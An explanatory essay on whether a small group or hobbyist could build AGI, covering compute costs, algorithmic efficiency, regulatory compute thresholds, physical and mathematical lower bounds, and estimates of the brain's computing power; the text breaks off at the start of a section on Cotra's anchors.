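# Whether a small team or a hobbyist could build AGI, and how much algorithmic efficiency is left to find

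## What would it mean for a small group to build AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. The strongest AI systems so far have come from a handful of companies with thousands of employees and data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. Some people think this scale is needed only because of present methods. They argue that no law of physics requires an AI to use as much computing as today's systems do, so a few people with a better algorithm might build AGI on hardware they could rent or even own. Others expect AGI to need an enormous organisation, as the strongest systems so far have. The dispute is partly about facts, but much of it comes from people meaning different things by "build", "small" and "AGI".

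### How a language model comes about

Most leading AI systems are language models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the model trillions of tokens, compares each prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable next time.

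The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 1/1,024 gives 10 bits. Researchers average this over a large body of text, often per byte rather than per token, so that they can compare models that split text into tokens differently.

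A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers make it useful through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its output, and on math or programming problems where a computer can check the result. This last kind of training produced reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

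A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters that reads 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The total usually covers only the final training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. The cost of a run that uses a finished recipe therefore doesn't include the cost of finding that recipe, which matters to anyone with a small budget.

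When researchers train larger and larger models by the same method, the loss falls along a smooth curve, and a scaling law is an equation for that curve. A typical form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes (text is never fully predictable), and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. Suppose α is 0.1. Ten times the compute then shrinks the removable part of the loss by about a fifth, and halving it takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much compute. Returns like these help to explain why the budgets of the large labs have grown so fast. But A and α belong to one method, and another method may have another curve. Nor does any scaling law give the loss at which a model would count as AGI, if there is such a loss.

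### What an efficiency gain is

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Suppose an old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new one needs 10^23. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 10^24 / 10^23 = 10, because the old method would need ten times the compute to match it. A group that uses 10^23 FLOP on the new method has an effective compute of 10^24 FLOP relative to the old method.

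"Algorithmic" is used loosely here, since cleaner or better-chosen training data can produce the same saving. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter calls both "software progress". The factor of 10 is also the gain at one level of loss. If the two curves run parallel (with compute on a logarithmic scale), the gain is 10 everywhere. If the new method's curve is steeper, the gain might be 2 in a run that a hobbyist can afford and 100 in one that only a large lab can. Researchers call such an improvement scale-dependent, and a small team could invent one and see almost no gain in its own runs.

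Once an efficiency gain is public, it also does little to improve its inventor's position relative to competitors. Everyone's effective compute rises by the same factor, so a lab that had a thousand times the compute of a small rival still has a thousand times as much. But the gain does reduce the compute needed to match a capability level that some model has already reached. The yearly fall in that compute, measured in FLOP, is called catch-up progress.

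### What the money buys

Most people who want to train a model rent chips by the hour. The usual benchmark is the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $2.95 an hour for 28 November. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate at $3.53. I therefore use $3 as a round figure. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that, or 1.4 × 10^18 useful FLOP an hour. At $3 an hour, that is roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so the 10-billion-parameter model above would cost about $240,000 to train.

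| Band | Budget for compute | Training compute it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $1,000 to $10,000 | 5 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Small group | $1 million to $10 million | 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Well-funded startup | $100 million to $1 billion | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Frontier lab | $10 billion or more a year | 5 × 10^27 FLOP or more a year |

These figures could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's throughput, so a team that can train in 8 bits gets more computation for its money. Renting newer chips doesn't currently save money, because the B200 costs more than three times as much per hour as the H100 and does only a little over twice the 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI has listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known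 training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost $1 billion at the rental rate. Owners pay less than renters. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's own cost estimates, which spread the price of the hardware over its use and put the most expensive run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Labs seldom disclose these totals, and later models may well have used more computation.

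In the top band, computing and related facilities cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Any single training run gets far less than these totals, because the same money also pays for experiments and for serving customers.

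The bands sort groups by money, not headcount. Investors sometimes give a billion dollars to a few dozen people, and such a company belongs in the third row of the table despite its small staff.

### First, later, or with borrowed tools

The boldest version of the claim that a small group could build AGI is that it could do so before any large lab. The group would need an efficient method that the labs don't learn or discover before it finishes. If a lab can spend $10 billion on a training run and the group can spend $10 million, and compute is the only other difference between them, the group's method has to be about a thousand times as efficient as the lab's.

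Reproducing AGI after someone else has built it is much easier, because the goal is fixed. Suppose a lab trains the first AGI with 10^28 FLOP, which would cost about $20 billion at present prices. A small group with $10 million can buy one two-thousandth of that computing. Suppose also that the computing a dollar buys grows by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives for AI chips since 2023, and that published methods become three times as efficient each year (an assumption; the measured rates are very uncertain). The shortfall then shrinks by a factor of about 4.5 a year, and after about five years the group can train its own AGI using only published methods. It may take longer, because rental prices do not always follow the chips (the H100's rose in the autumn of 2026), and because a small budget benefits less from the efficiency gains if they are scale-dependent. The group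 would also still be behind the frontier, where the training compute of language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

The group could instead reach AGI using models and tools that large labs made. It might download a model whose parameters a company has published and do only the post-training. It might pay for access to a lab's best model and use it to do the research. Or it might use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The group's own compute use can then look tiny. DistilBERT, an early example described by Epoch AI, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. But Google had to train BERT first, so training both models took 103% of BERT's compute.

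Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others. If a student spends $100 to reproduce a model that cost a lab far more some years earlier, that is evidence about reproduction, because the student already knew it was possible and roughly how to do it. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, has estimated how many actors could afford to train AGI, but such estimates also concern people who already have the method. If a five-person company beats the labs on some test with a product that runs on a lab's model, that is evidence about what a small team can do with borrowed tools.

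Evidence against small groups also bears on some claims more than others. Large labs have trained nearly all the leading models, which counts against a small group being first but hardly at all against its catching up. Direct support for the boldest claim would require a small team to use its own method to train a model from scratch that beats anything the labs can train at the time with far more compute.

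### Which AGI

One common definition of AGI is a system that does most economically valuable work better than people do. OpenAI's charter has used a definition of this kind since 2018. Another definition is a system that can learn any intellectual skill a person can, from a comparable amount of instruction and practice, regardless of what it knows at the start.

Whether a small group could build AGI can depend on which definition is used. A program with the mind of a bright ten-year-old who has never been to school would meet the learning definition but be useless in a law firm. It might also be cheap to build, since nobody has had to train it on a library. To meet the work definition, it would have to learn law, medicine, accounting, programming and the rest, either through training that its makers pay for or through a long time on the job. It is at least as easy to picture a model that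 has read most of what people have written and does most desk work well, but cannot master an unfamiliar trade in a few weeks as a new employee would. A hobbyist's chances look better under the learning definition, where one good idea about how to learn might be most of what is needed. The work definition requires broad knowledge, which costs money. Requiring an AGI both to learn and to do the work is more demanding than either definition alone.

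### Why the answer matters for law

Several governments use training compute, sometimes together with the developer's revenue, to identify the AI models they regard as most dangerous, and AGI built cheaply would fall below both thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties for its provider, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* puts the additional threshold for a "large" developer at $500 million in annual revenue. At late-2026 prices, reaching the European compute threshold costs about $20 million and reaching New York's costs about $200 million. A group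 that built AGI for $10 million would stay below both, and would quite possibly have no revenue.

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* also allows the Commission to classify a model by its capabilities, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But officials would first have to learn that the model exists. The compute figure dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, with tens of models about to cross the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to one. Lawmakers amended the Act in May, but the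 European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated, gives practical aims for the change, such as addressing missing standards and national governance.

New York's law is narrower than when it was first enacted. The first version also covered models distilled from a larger one at a compute cost above $5 million, while California's equivalent law has no explicit clause of this kind, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The final text follows California on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the revenue threshold for large developers replaced an earlier test based on compute. Companies that only build on models developed by others, including through paid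 access, are not frontier developers under the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A small group that built AGI on another developer's model could therefore fall outside New York's law, even if that model had cost a lab a billion dollars to train.

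## What do physics and mathematics say about the least computing that intelligence needs?

The energy needed to train a model is the number of operations the method needs multiplied by the energy each operation takes. Physics limits only the energy per operation, and that limit is far below what present chips use. Physics therefore permits much more efficient AI, but this doesn't mean that a better algorithm exists. How many operations a task needs is a mathematical question, and mathematicians have proved few limits on that number that are relevant to AI.

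### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. Take a memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. Its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Resetting the cell to 0, whatever it held before, brings that entropy down to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, and therefore

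Q ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin), the Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per erased bit. Bérut and colleagues got close to the limit in a 2012 experiment with a tiny bead that a laser held in one of two positions.

An H100 draws about 700 watts and does about 10^15 FLOP per second at full speed, which is 7 × 10^−13 joules per FLOP. That is about 240 million times Landauer's figure, but the comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because one FLOP involves many operations on single bits. A 16-bit floating-point number can have 11 significant binary digits. To multiply two of them, a chip forms 11 × 11 = 121 products of single bits, adds these up with carries, then shifts and rounds the result. Each step uses logic gates that lose information. When an AND gate outputs 0, for instance, the input could have been any of three pairs, and on random inputs the gate loses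 about 1.2 bits on average. If a FLOP erases very roughly 1,000 bits, the minimum energy for a FLOP is about 3 × 10^−18 joules, and the H100 uses around 240,000 times that.

A training run of 10^28 FLOP would take about 2 billion kilowatt-hours at the H100's best efficiency. At the Landauer minimum, it would take about 8,000 kilowatt-hours, less than an average American home uses in a year.

Chips of the present kind will not reach Landauer's limit. Thermal noise would constantly flip bits stored with so little energy, and much of a chip's energy goes into charging its wires. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that conventional silicon chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. A different kind of computer could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, which applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer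 can in principle do any calculation reversibly, by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. There is no fixed physical minimum on the energy a reversible step uses. Nobody has built a reversible computer that is useful for AI.

Better hardware would do little to help a small group compete with the large labs. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an H100 costs 7 cents an hour, while renting one costs about $3 an hour. The larger benefit of using less energy per operation is that designers can fit more arithmetic into a chip before it overheats, but the large labs can buy those chips too.

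### Why physics leaves the number of operations open

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time takes 999,999 additions. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer with one addition, one multiplication and one division. The chip and the energy per operation are the same in both cases, and no measurement of the chip could have revealed that the formula exists.

Anyone who hopes that a hobbyist could build AGI is hoping for something like that formula. The small group in the earlier example needed a method about a thousand times as efficient as its rival's. No law of physics rules out such a method, but no law rules out a way to add two numbers a thousand times as efficiently either, and nobody expects to find one. To learn how much room is left, we would need a lower bound, which is a proof that every possible algorithm for a task takes at least a certain number of steps.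 An upper bound is much easier to establish, since a single working algorithm is enough.

Sorting shows how a lower bound works. A list of n items can be in n! different orders. Each comparison of two items has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Any method that sorts by comparing therefore needs at least log2(n!) comparisons, or roughly n log n. (All logarithms here are to base 2 unless written ln.) For a million items, the minimum is about 18.5 million comparisons. But the proof covers only methods that sort by comparing. The essayist Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that sorting numbers by their digits can take time roughly proportional to n.

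Without such restrictions, lower bounds have been extremely hard to prove. Consider the task of deciding whether any item in a list occurs twice. Until November 2026, the best lower bounds for ordinary logic circuits on problems of this kind grew only in proportion to the length of the input, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026). That is hardly more than the work of reading the list. Then two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed a better bound in an OpenAI paper on another subject. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, for ordinary circuits, the number of gates must grow at least as fast as n (log n)^η, where η is an unknown positive number.

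AI systems are now producing lower bounds quickly. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no circuit of additions and multiplications whose size grows only as a power of n can compute the permanent of an n by n matrix, a close relative of the determinant. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) says the conjecture they settled had been considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. None of these results concerns learning. To prove a lower bound for AGI, someone would first have to state AGI as a precise mathematical problem.

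Computer scientists have often settled for conditional bounds, which hold only if some unproved assumption is true. One such bound applies to attention, the step in which a language model relates each token of its input to the others. The usual method does about n² comparisons for n tokens. *Fast RoPE Attention* (2025) describes earlier work that found a sharp threshold. If the numbers involved stay below roughly the square root of log n, a program can approximate attention in little more than linear time. If they are larger, no program can do substantially better than n², provided that the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis says that no method can solve certain logic puzzles much faster than trying every combination. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved a weaker assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Trumpet’s 3 More Math and Science Results*).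 The strong version implies the weaker one, so it is false too. The disproof doesn't provide a faster way to compute attention, but it removes this reason to think that one can't exist.

### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform is a good test of how much efficiency experts can overlook, because it is one of the most studied calculations in computing and mathematicians now know its true cost. It takes n samples of a signal, x_0 to x_(n−1), and works out how strongly each frequency is present:

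X_k = Σ x_j × e^(−2πijk/n), summed over j from 0 to n − 1

Computing the Fourier transform of n samples directly takes about n multiplications for each of n outputs, or 10^12 for a million samples. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, splits the samples into even and odd positions, transforms each half by the same method, and combines the results with about n further operations. The halving takes log n rounds, so the total is about n log n. For a million samples that is 20 million operations, about 50,000 times fewer than the direct method needs on the same hardware.

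For six decades nobody improved on the n log n algorithm for the Fourier transform by more than a constant factor, or proved that n log n was the best possible. As late as 2014, *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* noted that no non-trivial lower bound was known without very strong assumptions. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its AI models, that takes on the order of n (log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 10^−13 (Cook, 2026, *Faster Fourier Transform*). For a million samples the saving is about three parts in ten trillion. Within a week outside contributors had raised ε to about 10^−3, according to Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records. That makes the saving about 0.3%.

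On 24 November OpenAI proved how many gates are needed to solve this problem with linear circuits, the standard setting for it. Each gate forms a weighted sum of two values already available. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that about n√(log n) gates are enough, apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm, and that every such circuit needs at least a constant times n√(log n).

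The faster method starts from a simpler transform that uses only plus and minus signs and can be written as a product of many sign-changing steps. When a circuit processes many suitably shifted inputs together, a polynomial predicts almost all of the results, and its degree grows only as the square root of the number of steps. The circuit then corrects the few results that the polynomial gets wrong. The proof of the lower bound shows that a smaller circuit could be turned into a low-rank matrix plus a matrix with few non-zero entries, and then shows that this is impossible.

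Ignoring constants, the largest possible saving is a factor of √(log n), the ratio of n log n to n√(log n). With a million samples, that is about 4.5. Saving a factor of 10 would take a signal with 2^100 samples, far more than anyone will ever record. Even the factor of 4.5 is out of reach in practice. Maier notes that the paper gives no explicit constants for the new method, and that the gate count leaves out the time spent moving data, which dominates the running time of real programs. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, similarly finds that most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms have constant factors too large for them to help at any practical size.

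So experts had missed a better method for sixty years, and the improvement was small. The same thing happened with multiplying very large integers. Harvey (2026) writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that n log n was widely believed to be optimal there too. Harvey had co-invented the n log n method that OpenAI's model improved on.

With matrix multiplication, experts erred in the other direction, expecting a faster method than is possible. This case is closer to AI, since nearly all the operations in training a language model are matrix multiplications. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n by n matrices, and many researchers expected that the exponent could fall to 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of this. OpenAI proved that the exponent is 9/4. Maier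 (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that the paper also gives a lower bound for every n of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

For n = 10,000, a realistic size in a large language model, the schoolbook method takes 10^12 multiplications and the new lower bound is 5 × 10^8. An older bound, 2.5n², was half as high. The new bound leaves room for at most a 2,000-fold saving, and no practical algorithm comes close to that. Strassen's method of 1969, with an exponent of 2.81, would cut the multiplications by a factor of about 6 at this size, before overheads. AI software mostly uses the schoolbook method because it suits the chips.

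A tight bound on matrix multiplication would not be a bound on AI either. It would apply to exact products of arbitrary matrices, and a developer can use rougher arithmetic, skip entries that hardly matter, or design a model that needs fewer products. Gwern lists several ways around a complexity bound, including accepting approximate answers and changing the problem. For example, finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is a famous intractable problem, yet by 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the optimum. Learning to do a person's job leaves much more freedom to approximate or change the problem than computing a Fourier transform, which has one right answer. The fact that little room is left to improve the Fourier transform is therefore weak evidence that little room is left in AI.

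### How much a learner must see and store

A few limits do apply to learning. The simplest concerns data. Suppose a learner has to pick out the correct rule from N candidates, and each example gives it one yes-or-no answer. As with sorting, k answers can distinguish at most 2^k rules, so the learner needs at least log2 N examples in the worst case. A million candidates take 20 examples, and a rule with 10 billion bits of freedom takes 10 billion. If an approximately correct rule is good enough, a standard result is that

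(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

independent examples suffice to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases.

This rules out a learner that starts with no assumptions and masters a complicated trade from a handful of examples. But N depends on what the learner assumes. If its designer has built in the right assumptions, few candidates remain and a little data is enough. A limit on data also sets only a very weak limit on computing, since it requires only that the learner do enough computing to read its examples. The obvious way to find the right rule is to try all N candidates, which for 10 billion bits of freedom means 2^(10 billion) trials. We don't know how much faster a clever method can be.

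In 2016 Ran Raz proved one of the few theorems that link the amount of data a learner needs to another resource, in this case memory. To identify a hidden parity rule on n bits (whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd), a learner needs either memory that grows as n² or a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. With enough memory, about n examples are sufficient. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a bound of the same kind, for a form of regression, among OpenAI's October results. Such theorems apply to particular artificial problems, and nobody has one for learning language.

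An AGI that does most people's work must know a great deal or be able to look it up, so storage matters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which a model can only memorise, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. A 16-bit parameter cannot hold more than 16 bits, so a better method could improve on the 2-bit and 3.6-bit figures by perhaps 4 to 8 times at most.

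A model with 10 million parameters can therefore hold only a few megabytes of knowledge, so it can't memorize medicine, law and engineering. But a group that can afford billions of parameters doesn't need a frontier lab's budget just to store facts. Suppose an AGI needs 10 billion bits of knowledge, which is only a guess. At 2 bits per parameter, it needs 5 billion parameters. If every token of the training text supplied one new bit, a single pass through the text would take 6 × (5 × 10^9) × 10^10 = 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $600 of rented computing. A thousand passes would cost $600,000.

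How efficiently a model stores knowledge also depends on its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the useful knowledge stored after 100 exposures fell by a factor of about 20. Labelling each text with its source largely reversed the loss. This simple change produced a large gain, but only relative to a poor baseline.

### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in 2006 that intelligence can't, in one precise sense, rest on the single short, elegant algorithm that some people hope for. His paper, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity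 of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Legg showed that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

The proof is short. Given any predictor p, write a program that runs p and outputs the opposite of each prediction. p then gets every step of the resulting sequence wrong. The program is only slightly longer than p, because it only adds an instruction to flip the prediction. So every predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than itself. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence it fails on must be more complex than n, so p's own complexity must be at least roughly n. This holds even with unlimited data and computing time.

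The theorem rules out a short program that learns everything up to a high level of complexity, but it leaves open whether a short program could learn most of what people care about. Legg also showed that simple predictors can learn some sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, a program that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that becomes all 0s after some point, however complex its beginning. The theorem relies on sequences built to make a given predictor fail, and there is no reason to expect such sequences to be common in the world.

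The code that trains a language model might be 100 kilobytes long, or 800,000 bits. By Legg's theorem, a slightly longer program can generate a sequence that this code will never learn to predict, but such code still produces useful models. Complexity in the theorem is the length of a program, not its running time, so the theorem gives no minimum number of operations.

Legg's further conclusion may matter more to someone working alone. Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity. A person who had found a very powerful learning algorithm might therefore be unable to prove that it works, and would have to run it to find out.

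## What does the human brain show about how little computing is enough?

A person can learn almost any job with a brain that runs on about 20 watts, roughly 3% of what a single H100 draws. This is the best evidence that AGI doesn't need a data centre. But the brain gives only an upper bound on the computing needed, and it doesn't show us what method it uses. Comparing it with a training run also requires converting its activity into FLOP, which is difficult because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic.

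### Carlsmith's estimate

Most later writers start from a report by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods.

The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through connections called synapses. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a neuron spikes perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second. Multiplying the number of synapses by the spike rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. A simple model of what one event does to the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100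 in case the truth is more complicated. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning, and slower signals such as hormones, don't push the total above this range.

Another method takes the computing a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives an example based on image recognition. A network of the time used about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP per second at ten images a second, which is about a person's speed. Suppose that recognising images occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that fully matching people would take 100 times as much computing as the network used. The whole brain would then need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". Scaling up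 from the retina instead gives 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP per second, depending on the model of the retina.

The remaining two methods get less weight. A computer running on the brain's 20 watts at Landauer's limit could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP per second. Comparing the brain's internal communication with that of supercomputers gives an estimate of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. If his central figure is right, two or three H100s, rented for less than $10 an hour in total, provide as much raw computing power as a brain.

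The method estimates a speed that is sufficient but may be more than necessary. Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to cross that river, but a better design may need far fewer. The estimate could also be too low. One team found that they needed a deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single detailed model neuron. If reproducing each real neuron takes as much computing, the whole brain would require about 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates.

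### Revisions since 2020

Later work has not narrowed the range much. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists the computing needed for standard neuron models. The simplest takes 4 to 40 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. For 10^11 neurons, the simple model needs 4 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second and the detailed one about 10^17, before counting synapses. Both results fall within Carlsmith's range, but they only weakly support it because nobody knows which model is detailed enough. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a figure of this kind only as a yardstick, accurate to within a factor of ten.

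Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, gives a lower estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Using the lower figures for synapses and spikes and allowing 1 FLOP per event, Byrnes arrives at 10^14 FLOP per second as a "very conservative upper bound". Byrnes expects the real figure to be even lower, mainly because copying a machine part by part is wasteful. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, emulating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor, perfectly strained a 3-gigahertz PC in 2011, but 25-megahertz PCs had played the same games well enough in the 1990s.

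Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single 2023 gaming PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AGI as capable and as fast as the mathematician John von Neumann, once researchers have had a few years to refine the method. At the time, the median estimate from 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was that a less demanding kind of AGI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, several thousand times what Byrnes thinks is enough. Byrnes suspects they were assuming no important new algorithms. If so, the two figures don't really conflict.

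### The price of a lifetime

A brain learns while it works, so its training compute is its speed multiplied by its age. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, and

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This is the usual estimate of lifetime compute, the number of operations a brain performs from birth to adulthood. At the rate used so far, 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, renting that much computing would cost $2 million, which a small group could raise. About 320 H100s would finish the computation in three months.

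| Speed of the brain (FLOP per second) | Source of the figure | Lifetime compute (FLOP) | Cost at late-2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 10^22 | $20,000 |
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 10^23 | $200,000 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 10^24 | $2 million |
| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's range | 10^26 | $200 million |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith gives less than 10% to needing more | 10^30 | $2 trillion |

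Rental prices matter much less than the uncertainty about the brain. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) found rates from about $2 to $12 an hour, at which 10^24 FLOP would cost $1.4 million to $8.5 million.

In 2025, a commenter on one of Byrnes's later posts put lifetime compute at perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP and its cost at about $200,000, falling to about $30,000 in five years. At the rate used here, the same computation costs $600,000, but using 8-bit arithmetic on H100s at $2 an hour would bring it down to about $200,000. For the commenter's forecast to hold, the computing that a dollar buys must grow by about 46% a year. That is close to Epoch AI's figure for chips, but renters have not yet benefited. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median rate for chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 an hour in October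 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026.

AI developers have already passed the estimated computing of a human lifetime. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which equals the commenter's lifetime budget. Grok 4's training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 500 lifetimes at Carlsmith's central figure. That would equal one lifetime only if the brain did 5 × 10^17 FLOP per second, which is above Carlsmith's range. So if the central figure is roughly right, the large labs have had more than enough computing for years but have not known how to use it as the brain does.

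Compared with a language model, the brain needs far less computing for learning relative to what it needs for use. Byrnes notes that raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computing of one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. If an AGI resembled the brain in this respect, anyone with enough computing to run it for a few decades' worth of thinking could also train it from scratch.

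### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used the 10^15 figure in a 2020 draft report that forecast when AI would transform the world. Cotra used several methods, called anchors, to estimate the training compute such AI would need, and gave each method a weight.

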